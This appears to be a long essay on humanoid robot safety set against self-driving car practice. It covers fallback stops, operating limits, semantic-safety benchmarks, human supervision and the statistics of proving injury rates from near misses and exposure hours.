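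Their robot, also a Unitree G1, has two policies. Under one, the robot takes an object from a conveyor cart, walks to another spot and releases it. The other is a fallback controller that brings the robot to an upright stance with its arms in a set position. The team treats this stance as the robot's minimal risk condition.

Let x be the robot's state at the moment someone presses the button, including the positions and speeds of its joints. The team defines V(x) as the probability that the fallback controller succeeds from there:

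V(x) = Pr(the robot reaches the final stance within the time limit and stays safe at every moment until then, starting from x)

Control engineers call this a reach-avoid problem, because the robot has to reach one set of states while avoiding another. Here it has to avoid falls, forbidden collisions and joints pushed past their limits. The safe-stoppable set contains every state where V(x) is at least a chosen level α, such as 0.99. This set depends on the fallback controller as well as the robot, so a better controller makes it larger.

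Nobody can calculate V exactly for a robot with 29 joints, so the team trained a neural network to estimate it:

1. Run the task and record the states the robot passes through.
2. Load some of those states into a simulator, trigger the fallback controller from each one, and label the state 1 if the stop succeeds and 0 if it fails.
3. Train the network on these labels. Each label is only a yes or a no, but the training method pushes the network's output towards the underlying probability.
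4. Find the situations in which the network makes its largest errors, sample new runs more densely there, and train again.

The last step matters because most states are easy to judge, so training on them improves the network little. In simulation, the final network identified 87.9% of the states from which a stop would fail, after training on 7,339 labelled states. A network trained on about as many evenly spaced states identified 78.3%. With 12,564 evenly spaced states it reached 89.2%, so the targeted sampling mainly saved simulation time.

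Even with evenly spaced sampling, a stop would have failed from about 28% of the states in this simple task. Most of these failures were collisions, not falls. The robot's feet stayed in place, but its upper body hit something on the way to the final stance because the fallback controller does not account for the surroundings. The risk was highest while the robot picked up or put down the object, and low while it walked. In a kitchen, an arm returning to its set position could sweep a pan off the hob or hit someone standing next to the robot.

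For the hardware test, Sun and colleagues recorded five new runs on the physical robot. The network identified 94.1% of the unsafe states but only 70.0% of the safe ones, so it would have raised a false alarm in 30% of the states from which the robot could have stopped safely. The labels came from stops replayed in the simulator, so the test shows that the network can handle the states a real robot gets into, but is weaker evidence about whether the real robot would have stayed on its feet.

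When the team increased the simulated floor's friction beyond the range used in training, the share of unsafe states that the network detected fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. On a floor with more grip, the feet no longer slide slightly during a hard stop, so the robot tips over their edges. A home robot that walks from tiles onto a rubber-backed mat encounters this kind of change several times a day.

The paper also claims that the network can satisfy SIL 2, an industrial reliability level, because it catches more than 99% of unsafe states at its most cautious setting. That result doesn't establish SIL 2, which for a safety function in continuous use requires less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, including faults in the sensors and computers. The 99% figure is a detection rate on simulated states, and at the same setting the network also misjudged 38% of the safe ones. The August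 study, which has three authors in common with this one, accepts that such a network can reduce the risk but says it doesn't supply the failure rates that certification needs.

A reliable version of the network could still let software slow the robot down, or stop it early, as V(x) began to drop. The team has yet to connect the network to the robot's controls. This approach would work best when the danger builds up gradually, as when a robot walks faster and faster. When a hand reaches into a cart, V(x) may drop within a fraction of a second, and by then triggering the stop causes the collision. For those cases, the team suggests a separate recovery policy that first brings the robot back to a state from which it can stop safely.

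### A robot that sits down

Agility Robotics, an American company, has deployed humanoids in warehouses and factories for several years. Its *Built for the Real World* says that an earlier version of its robot, Digit, took safety commands from a controller outside its body and fell over if communication with that controller failed. Agility then put a safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop. The company still decided that this wasn't enough to protect people, so it kept its robots behind barriers.

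In September 2026 it unveiled Digit 5, designed to work without them. The robot watches for people and, depending on what it detects, moves out of the way, stops or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

Sitting or kneeling addresses the fail-passive gap more directly than standing still does. The robot has less far to fall, and if the posture is stable without power, it can switch off its motors and complete a category 1 stop. But the gap remains for the second or two it takes to get into that posture, because the robot needs power, working legs and a functioning balancing policy to make the movement.

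The manoeuvre also relies on early warning. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers more than three metres in two seconds, so the robot has to detect them from further away than that, and a corner may hide them until they are much closer. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on sensing from outside the robot and on a pendant that lets a supervisor stop it. Fixed cameras could detect people round the corner, but the robot would then depend on a communication link again, so a lost signal has to trigger a controlled descent and not the collapse that the earlier Digit suffered.

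Digit's person detection is one of the clearer cases of car safety technology moving into a humanoid. It runs on a computer and operating software that Nvidia extended from its self-driving platform, including a section of the chip that handles safety functions and is physically separate from the main processors. This technology provides a way to run a detector reliably, but Agility still has to show that the detector finds people and that the robot responds to them safely. Nvidia says final certification by an outside body is still to come.

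Agility aims only for people and robots to share a space without touching the same things. Its former product chief, Melonee Wise, called this cooperative safety in a 2025 talk covered by Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025). This approach leaves handovers unsolved. Sitting down when someone approaches suits a warehouse, where the robot can put down its box and trained workers know to walk around it. But in a narrow hallway at home, a seated robot could block the way out during a fire.

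A company could also give its robot wheels. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) notes that humanoids with legs are less predictable and pose a greater risk near people than similar machines on wheels. A wide, heavy base with brakes restores most of the car's stability. However, a robot on this base can't climb stairs or cross high thresholds, and the base doesn't help with the hot oil or the patient.

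### Emergency braking indoors

When Xpeng presented its humanoid IRON in 2025, it said the robot supports indoor automatic emergency braking (AEB), a term taken from cars. In a car, AEB estimates the time to a collision and brakes if the driver or the driving software hasn't reacted. Xpeng didn't explain in its announcement what the indoor version does, and the name could cover anything from slowing the robot's walk to freezing its arms.

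If automatic emergency braking (AEB) works in a robot as it does in a car, it assumes that the hardest possible stop is the safest. That is true for a car on four tyres, but a biped can fall if it stops too hard. A biped needs a version that tracks the position of its feet and brakes only as hard as its balance allows, so it needs more distance to stop and must start braking earlier. AEB also reacts to objects in the vehicle's path, but a robot can hit someone with its elbow while standing still. The system would need to distinguish a hand reaching for a cup the robot is holding from a hand the robot is about to hit, or it would interrupt every handover.

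The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that an Xpeng humanoid fell over on stage in Shenzhen and that a different robot collided with an elderly spectator in Chengdu and injured them. The fall had no reported connection with emergency braking, but it shows that the Xpeng robot can lose its balance in front of an audience. Xpeng plans to start producing IRON in January 2027 and launch it in the second quarter, with showrooms among its first workplaces, according to TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026). Showroom visitors won't have had a warehouse worker's training, and some will bring children. Before then, Xpeng could publish how far IRON travels and how often it falls when emergency braking is triggered while it has one foot in the air and is carrying something heavy.

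## Operating limits, open-ended instructions and human supervision

A robotaxi seldom has to make an emergency stop, partly because its operator keeps it within its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions it is designed to handle. An ODD typically specifies a mapped part of a city, certain types of road, a top speed, and a maximum intensity of rain or fog. A home robot needs an ODD too, but its developer can't list some of the most important conditions, and the robot's sensors can't check others.

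### How a robotaxi checks its limits

The car can check most of these limits while it drives. Many times a second, it compares its position with a stored map that includes each street's speed limit. Fog and heavy rain scatter the lidar's light and shorten the cameras' range, and from these effects the car can estimate how far it can still see. The operator can also watch the forecast and pause the fleet before a storm. The car may not detect ice until a wheel slips, so the operator may have to suspend service when the temperature is near freezing. If conditions go beyond a limit during a trip, the car tries to reach its minimal risk condition.

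A self-driving car's task needs hardly any checking because the passenger only chooses a destination, which is a point on the map. The app can reject an address outside the service area before the car moves. The destination also doesn't change what counts as good driving.

### Writing an ODD for a home

For a humanoid that does chores in a flat, a first draft might look like this:

| Entry | Draft limit | Can the developer list it? | Can the robot sense it? |
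|---|---|---|---|
| Place | One mapped flat without stairs | Yes | Yes, though furniture moves |
| Speed | Walking at up to 0.5 m/s | Yes | Yes |
| Floor | Dry and level, no loose rugs | Yes | Partly; clear water is hard to see |
| People | Adults who know the robot | Yes | Partly; a child is visible, an adult's weak grip or confusion may not be |
| Objects | Under 3 kg, not sharp or hot | Only by broad category | Partly; an image often doesn't show weight, heat or contents |
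| Tasks | Fetching, carrying and tidying | No; each word covers thousands of actions | No; one movement can serve a safe task or a harmful one |

Better sensors would help with some of this. A thermal camera can detect a hot pan, and a force sensor in the wrist can weigh a box as the robot starts to lift it. The ODD's entry for people is harder to enforce. A robotaxi company can suspend service when it snows, but a family can't keep a toddler out of the kitchen. When she walks in, the robot is outside its ODD and may be holding a pan of hot oil.

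A robot's ODD needs an entry for tasks, which a car's ODD doesn't. A flat with 200 movable objects and 20 places to put them allows 4,000 requests of the form "put this there". Whether each one is safe may depend on whether a baby, a dog or a confused grandparent is at home. There are eight combinations of who is present, which makes 32,000 cases. Most are harmless, but a medicine bottle on a low shelf becomes dangerous when a baby visits. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on an earlier generation of its robot models, calls the commonsense constraints of such places "innumerable".

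The researcher Alexander Robey explains in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that older robots could often just shut down at a preset limit because engineers could anticipate most of the risks. That approach still suits the entries for speed and place, but the entry for tasks has no single number that could trigger a shutdown.

### Correct movements that do harm

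*What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes an imagined care home in 2036 where a resident tells a humanoid to run a bath, "nice and toasty". The robot could walk to the bathroom, turn the tap smoothly and touch nobody, but still fill the bath with water at 60°C, which can cause a serious burn in about five seconds. Another resident asks for water to take with her pills. The robot could decide to fetch the pills too and bring her neighbour's bottle, even if its grip and path were perfect.

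Collision checking inherited from driving would pass both handing over the right pill bottle and handing over the wrong one. The checker uses positions, speeds and shapes to predict whether two things will touch. The two bottles have the same shape and stand on the same shelf, so the checker has to give the same result for both. Limits on contact force don't help either, because handing over the wrong pills takes no more force than handing over the right ones.

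Learned policies have a similar weakness. The HazardArena benchmark pairs safe tasks with unsafe ones that require the same movement, and VLAs carried out both, according to *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026).

Stopping may not prevent harm. For example, a robot that stops after turning on a bath tap lets the bath overflow. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes household tests in which the request is neutral, the danger develops during the task, and the robot has to remove the danger and finish the job.

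For a few tasks, ordinary engineering works better than judgement. A valve that limits the bath tap to about 44°C prevents most scalds whatever the robot does, and a locked cupboard keeps the robot away from medicine. But someone has to foresee each hazard and fit a device for it, so this approach works best when the list of tasks is short.

### What the ASIMOV benchmarks measure

Semantic safety means judging whether an action is harmful in its context. Google DeepMind has tested it with the ASIMOV benchmarks, introduced in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. The second version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), started from US hospital reports of real injuries. In one, a three-year-old had put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model being tested receives a description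 of the scene and predicts the most likely injury and its severity. It then receives a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother at once, and predicts how the action would change the risk and how severe the injury would be afterwards.

The benchmark has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images paired with a physical limit, such as a maximum weight for the robot to lift. Human raters supplied the correct answers. In September 2025 the results were:

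- **Recognising the type of injury from text:** GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3%.
- **Judging what an action would do to the risk:** the top models scored 74%, and 66% on how severe the injury would then be.
- **Recognising risks in video:** Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 points lower than on text, and GPT-5 scored 40 points lower.
- **Choosing the last moment to step in:** Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos.
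- **Respecting the robot's physical limits:** models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

The models did best at reading about dangers and worse at the skills a robot needs to prevent them. Smaller models, which are easier to run on the robot itself, generally scored even lower.

Newer models do much better on related tests. When Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's steps and passes the movements to a VLA, it published a comparison with its predecessor and two rivals. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, reproduces the scores:

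| Test | ER 1.6 | GPT 5.6 Sol | Opus 5 | ER 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following safety instructions | 47.2% | 91.4% | 95.9% | 97.9% |
| Noticing people within 1 metre | 51.1% | 83.4% | 77.1% | 93.0% |

The improvement over ER 1.6 is large for a model only about four months newer. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) also reports that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is near and lets it resume once the area is clear.

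This feature is still too slow to be the only protection. Utomo notes that the model's streaming interface accepts one image per second. Between two images, a person walking at 1.6 m/s can cover the whole metre. One metre is also less than half the separation that the ISO/TS 15066 formula gave for a robot moving at 1 m/s. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes an earlier version of the feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

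The latest benchmark in the series, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with ER 2 in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists the four abilities it tests: refusing tasks that break operating limits, triggering a stop after a fault or when someone comes too close, blocking tasks that the VLA probably can't do, and asking a person when an instruction or scene is unclear. Blocking those tasks is like a self-driving car detecting the edge of its ODD, and asking a person is like calling a remote assistant. The launch posts give no ASIMOV-Agentic scores and refer readers to a separate technical report.

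*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't address what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Even a model with a perfect score could therefore lack important facts about its site. For example, it may identify pills as a poisoning risk to children but have no information that a particular household keeps two people's pills in one drawer.

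### Recognising a risk and then causing it

The ASIMOV-2.0 questions don't put the model in control of a robot. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang et al., 2026) compared models' answers about a risk with their actions. The researchers built 91 simulated household scenes in which carrying out the request would cause harm, so the only safe response was to decline. In one, the robot is asked to close a microwave door while a cat is in the way. They tested twelve vision-language models, which controlled an arm by choosing moves such as "pick" and "place".

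When asked to assess the requests, ten of the twelve models rated more than 87% of them as risky. When the models controlled the arm, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused in more than 70% of runs. GPT-6 Astra rated closing the microwave as risky, then planned to avoid the cat but hit it. Across all twelve models, 27.3% of runs ended in a refusal for safety reasons, 35.3% in some other failure and 37.4% in harm.

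Poisoning was the worst category, with the models causing harm in 61.1% of runs and refusing in 6.7%. The tasks involved putting a closed bottle of medicine or cleaning fluid next to food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten. In one run, Fable 5.2 placed medicine beside a baby while "staying clear of the baby". A driving system would make the same mistake, because it treats the baby as an obstacle to avoid.

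The VLAs almost never declined dangerous instructions. The π0.5 model caused harm in 19.0% of runs as released and in 34.6% after fine-tuning on harmless demonstrations of similar tasks, which had made it better at following instructions, including dangerous ones. Fine-tuning a driving model for housework could likewise make the robot more harmful as it becomes more useful.

These figures don't predict how often a home robot would hurt someone, because all 91 requests were dangerous. The simulator also has no fire or poison, so "harm" means the robot created a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. The comparison between judging and acting is still informative, because the scenes and requests were the same both times. In 48.7% of the harmful runs, the model's written reasoning never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Reminding the models that the people and animals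 were living beings reduced harm from 37.4% to 30.4%.

### Human supervision

If the software misses a danger, a person may still catch it. How well that works depends on what the person can see and how much time they have.

| Supervisor | What they can see | How fast they must act | What the machine does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver | The whole road, directly | Within a second or two, often without warning | Keeps driving |
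| Remote assistant for a robotaxi | Camera views and the car's map of its surroundings | Usually seconds or longer | Drives on cautiously or waits, and handles emergencies itself |
| Teleoperator of a robot | The robot's camera views, often with little sense of touch | A fraction of a second during contact | Follows the operator's movements, or holds its pose if the link fails |
| Bystander | The robot and the room, but not its next movement | About a second if it starts to fall | Continues until someone stops it |

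An attentive driver has the best view, but paying attention for hours with nothing to do is difficult, and the operator in the Tempe crash was looking down at her phone. Robotaxi companies avoid this problem by giving remote staff questions that can wait. Waymo's staff might confirm whether a lane is closed, for example, while the car still does the driving. But during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars sent so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that replies fell behind and some cars held up traffic.

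A robot can't always stop and wait for an answer. If it asks for help while lifting a patient, it has to keep its balance and its grip until someone replies.

A teleoperator can take over the robot's movements directly. When the robot maker 1X opened orders for its home humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, it offered to have staff guide the robot remotely through chores it couldn't yet do. In the Google DeepMind figures that Utomo reproduces, ER 2 scored higher when its instructions went to a human teleoperator (74.0%) than when they went to a VLA (60.0%). But with a total delay of a quarter of a second, a hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 12.5 centimetres before a correction reaches it. The robot therefore needs its own limits on force and speed even when a person is in control.

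A bystander in a home may be a child or a patient the robot is carrying. An adult who sees the robot pick up a pill bottle can't tell whether it is the right one without reading the label. The stop button may be out of reach, and pressing it at the wrong moment can make a humanoid fall.

Remote help also depends on the robot detecting that it needs help. The models in Chang and colleagues' study often failed to detect the hazard, so they would not have called for help. Of their safety refusals, 88% came before the arm had moved. Having a person approve risky tasks in advance would therefore suit these models better than having someone wait for a call partway through.

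Human help takes time. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day, 99% of them as intended, makes 100 mistakes a day. Even if the robot could recognise each mistake beforehand and a person could resolve it in 30 seconds, that person would spend 50 minutes a day on each robot. Unnecessary questions from the robot would add to this.

### Keeping early robots within narrow limits

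Companies can reply that nobody is deploying unrestricted robots around young children. Tesla's factory robots work on specific tasks in supervised areas, and Agility kept its earlier robots behind barriers. Rachman and colleagues note that most deployed robots are still single-purpose industrial machines, of which around 5 million are in use.

Operating limits work well for robots that do one task in a marked area. Engineers can list the objects, train the workers and decide in advance what the robot should do when something goes wrong. A request to move a box from rack A to rack B is as easy to check as a taxi passenger's destination. So the fourth assumption in the car's safety case, that conditions and tasks are bounded, largely holds for these robots.

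Each new type of task a robot takes on needs its own hazard analysis and tests. Robot companies could plan to start small and expand as evidence accumulates, as robotaxi services did, but less of their earlier evidence would apply after each expansion. A taxi service's cars still do the same job in a new district, so much of the evidence from the old districts remains relevant. If a robot that folds towels starts handing out medicine, its performance with towels tells us almost nothing about whether it will pick the right bottle.

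A general-purpose robot may also be physically able to carry out requests that its developer never approved, so something outside the model has to block them. A car's task doesn't need this kind of enforcement, because a driving network can only drive. The simplest safeguard is a list of approved tasks with conditions attached, such as fetching named objects but never medicine. Even this is difficult to apply to free-form speech, because a person can ask for "the white bottle" without saying that it contains medicine.

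Narrow limits conflict most directly with what companies promise. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) argues that robotics has to move "past single-task automation toward general-purpose intelligence". On the same day, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official description, told users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Read literally, the restriction rules out the care home and probably most kitchens.

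## What road mileage proves and what robots have instead

A company that keeps its robot within narrow limits still has to show how often the robot hurts people under those limits. Developers of self-driving cars can do this by counting crashes over millions of miles, but no general-purpose robot has a comparable record.

### The rule of three

Suppose a machine causes serious injuries at an average rate λ per mile or per hour, and each injury is independent of the others. The probability that it covers n miles or hours without causing one is:

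P(no injuries) = e^(−λn)

The higher the rate, the less likely a long run without injuries becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 3 million miles without an injury, engineers can use the statistical rule of three to say with 95% confidence that the true injury rate is below one per million miles.

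*Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to US road deaths. Human drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that a self-driving fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that it was no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

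That distance assumes no deaths. After one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the distance rises to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and record about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't prove a car safe before its release. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same formula requires only about 4 million miles without an injury.

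### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but it doesn't settle the question of deaths. Koopman told The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that a billion miles would be necessary, and Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. It does have enough for injuries:

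| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human figure for reported injuries, because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

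The figure for serious crashes is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Even if Waymo's long-run average for that distance were nine, roughly the top of the 95% confidence interval, the reduction would still be about 85%.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, checked the record with a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged which ones an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers'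 in Austin, where the sample was small.

A third comparison, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

Teoh and colleagues found that nearly half the driverless Waymo cars in their sample of crashes were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as injuries did. Critics also object that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. The New Republic notes that most of the miles come from cities with good driving conditions.

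Others dispute the choice of benchmark. The group Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's for-hire drivers and concluded that Waymo had a higher rate of serious crashes, but Miller rejects this finding in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*. These objections limit where the result applies, but they don't seem large enough to overturn it, since Waymo did better under three methods with different weaknesses.

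### What the comparison depends on

| What researchers need | Self-driving cars | General-purpose robots |
|---|---|---|
| A common unit of exposure | The mile | No agreed unit |
| A human baseline | Police and insurance records | No ready figure for injuries per hour of housework |
| Mandatory incident reports | A federal order covering automated driving | General rules for workplaces and consumer products |
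| A large fleet doing one task | Roughly 3,000 Waymo cars | Smaller fleets, with tasks that vary by robot and site |

Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The first versions of its order covered even trivial contact, but in June 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold to roughly the level at which human drivers have to call the police.

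The order doesn't require companies to report mileage. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles but its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate the competitors' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates for this reason. Researchers could do the same for robots, for example by checking whether falls cause a growing share of injuries, but they would need complete incident reports.

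### Hours, tasks and contacts

The unit used to measure injury rates can change which robot looks safer. Suppose two warehouse robots each injure someone once in 100,000 tasks, but one completes 20 tasks an hour and the other completes five. They are equally safe per task, but the faster one injures people four times as often per hour. A manager with a fixed number of boxes to move may care more about the rate per task, but someone who works beside the robot for a whole shift should care about the rate per hour.

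Hours also need a definition. A home robot might stay on all day but move for only two hours, and counting all 24 would make its injury rate look 12 times lower. Counting intended contacts makes sense for handovers or lifting patients, because each contact is a chance to hurt someone, but it would miss cases where a humanoid falls on a person it wasn't meant to touch. The most useful unit is probably an hour of movement with a person nearby, reported with the number of tasks and intended contacts of each type.

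A human baseline for housework is harder to construct than one for driving. US emergency departments record which products were involved in injuries, and time-use surveys estimate how long people spend on chores, so researchers could combine the two into a rough injury rate. That rate would leave out burns and other injuries that people treat at home.

People doing housework probably injure themselves more often than they injure anyone else. A robot that chops vegetables removes the risk to the cook's fingers but creates a new one for a child who walks past. A fair comparison would therefore report injuries to the person doing the work separately from injuries to everyone else. Otherwise a robot could score well just because it replaces the person most likely to be hurt, much as an empty car has no passengers to injure.

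### What the public records contain

US employers have to report work-related deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and losses of an eye to the workplace safety regulator. Manufacturers have to tell the consumer product regulator when they learn that a product may pose a serious hazard. Neither rule requires them to report how many hours the robots worked. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* notes that robot-related injuries have no standard codes, which makes it hard to establish how often they happen.

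Konda (2026) had to use a keyword search to find 1,076 robot-related workers' compensation claims in Ohio between 2001 and 2020. The safety magazine ISHN cites 41 robot-related deaths in the US over 26 years, 83% of which involved stationary robots. These records mostly predate humanoids in workplaces, and they don't include hours of exposure, so no one can calculate injury or death rates from them even for older robots.

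The public record for humanoids consists largely of news stories collected by incident databases. Several involve robots made by Unitree. In July 2025, its H1 robot thrashed during a test, brought down a crane and narrowly missed technicians, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025). OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes an incident that December involving the smaller G1. In August 2026, several humanoids lost control or crashed into barriers before two robotics events in Beijing, causing property damage but no reported injuries, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026).

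The AI Incident Database also lists a June 2026 incident in Xinjiang in which a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the abdomen. The robot was performing martial-arts moves near children without clear barriers. The boy's mother said he was not seriously hurt, and engineers said the robot was working "as intended" (Prada, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*). A reporting system that covered only malfunctions would miss this case, because the kick was part of the show.

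These entries show what kinds of accident are possible, but not how likely they are. Journalists are more likely to hear about a kick at a public show than a crushed finger in a warehouse, and the number of stories will probably rise as companies sell more robots, even if each robot becomes safer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) illustrates the problem using data on self-driving cars. The number of incidents rose very slightly over time, while the number per million miles fell, though neither trend was statistically significant. The count also mixed crashes with near misses and software anomalies.

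### Three million hours without an injury

Suppose a company wants to show that its robot causes fewer than one serious injury per million hours. By the rule of three, it needs about 3 million hours without a serious injury. If it has 1,000 robots and each works 2,000 hours a year, that takes 18 months. If one serious injury happens along the way, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours, or nearly two and a half years.

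Even this rate may be too high for homes. If a million households each used a robot for two hours a day, they would suffer about 730 serious injuries a year. Showing that the rate was a hundred times lower would take 300 million hours of operation. Tesla's planned robot Academy could log that many hours in about two years, but the robots would not be working in homes.

The calculation also assumes the software stays the same for the whole 18 months. If the company updates the robots every month, the robots log only about 167,000 hours on each version. With no injuries in that time, the upper bound for any one version is 18 serious injuries per million hours, far above the target.

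### Why road miles don't count

A company might want to reduce those 3 million hours by counting the miles its network has already driven in cars. The safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted on a mailing list in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), explains that Kalra and Paddock's argument works by "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used". Moving the network to a robot changes both the system and the way it is used.

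The overall injury rate depends on how often each situation comes up and how dangerous the machine is when it does:

λ = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

Here f is the number of times a situation occurs per hour, and p is the probability that the machine then causes a serious injury. A car never hands anyone a cup of tea, so f for handovers is zero on the road, and driving more miles provides no information about p. Some situations, such as a person stepping out from behind something, occur for both cars and robots. But p also depends on the machine's body, and a humanoid that stops as abruptly as a car may fall on the person.

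Insurers use credibility weighting when a customer's record is only partly relevant. They multiply the customer's own accident rate by a weight Z between 0 and 1, multiply the average rate of a wider group by 1 − Z, and add the two. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies this method to self-driving cars whose ODD changes. Z might reasonably stay high for a car entering a similar city, but it should be close to zero for a humanoid using the car's network. The humanoid's estimate would then depend almost entirely on the rate of a wider group, and there is no wider group of humanoids with a known injury rate.

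An update also changes the values of p, sometimes for the worse, so a robot's own earlier record becomes weaker evidence too. Waymo has the same problem because its 271.3 million miles combine many software versions. Suppose a new version drove 5 million of those miles and had serious crashes at the same rate as human drivers. It would have about one such crash, and the overall reduction would fall from 95% to 93%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Waymo therefore tests each version separately before release and uses the road record as a later check on that testing.

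A long record can still be evidence that the company's way of making updates is safe. Teoh and colleagues point out that their 68% reduction is similar to the 64% and 55% that earlier studies found for older versions. A robot company could make the same argument after years of updates without a rise in injuries.

### Learning from near misses

Near misses happen more often than injuries, so a company can measure their rate much sooner. It could count unexpected contacts too light to hurt anyone, stumbles, dropped objects and moments when a person had to intervene. If these events together occurred once every 1,000 hours, the fleet of 1,000 robots would record 96 of them in about two and a half weeks. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, 96 events are enough to estimate the rate to within 20%. The company would have that estimate soon enough to compare one monthly update with the next.

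Car companies already collect similar data. In 41% of the Waymo collisions that didn't involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Humanoid companies have less experience with this. An executive at the data company iMerit estimates that they are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in the systems needed to learn from failures (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*). iMerit has an interest in that conclusion, but the lack of public exposure data is consistent with it.

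Nobody yet knows how many robot near misses correspond to one serious injury, and the ratio surely differs by type of near miss. An update could halve light bumps while doubling the much smaller number of dropped pans, so the total would fall even though the robot had become more dangerous. Companies should therefore publish a separate count for each type and check which types precede injuries.

Some near misses leave no trace in the robot's sensor data. If a robot brings the wrong pills and the patient notices in time, its logs may show a normal delivery. The company would need patients and carers to report such cases, or reviewers to check a random sample of completed tasks.

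## Testing embodied foundation models before deployment

A company can count its robots' near misses only after the robots are deployed, so before then it has to rely on tests. Carmakers and robot makers use much the same tests.

| Test | What goes in | What is scored | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop prediction | Recorded sensor data | The distance between the model's planned movement and the recorded one | Errors that build up once the model's own actions change the scene |
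| Replay of recorded scenes | A recording in which the tested machine can move differently | Collisions, progress and rule-breaking over a few seconds | How people would have reacted to the machine |
| Closed-loop simulation | A virtual scene that responds to each action | Completed routes or tasks, sometimes with penalties for collisions | Anything the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
| World model | A starting image and the machine's actions | The same, or a judgement of the generated video | Events that look plausible in the video but wouldn't happen |
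| Real trials | The actual machine in an actual place | Completed tasks, human takeovers or ratings | Rare failures, and situations too dangerous to stage |

### Open-loop prediction and replay

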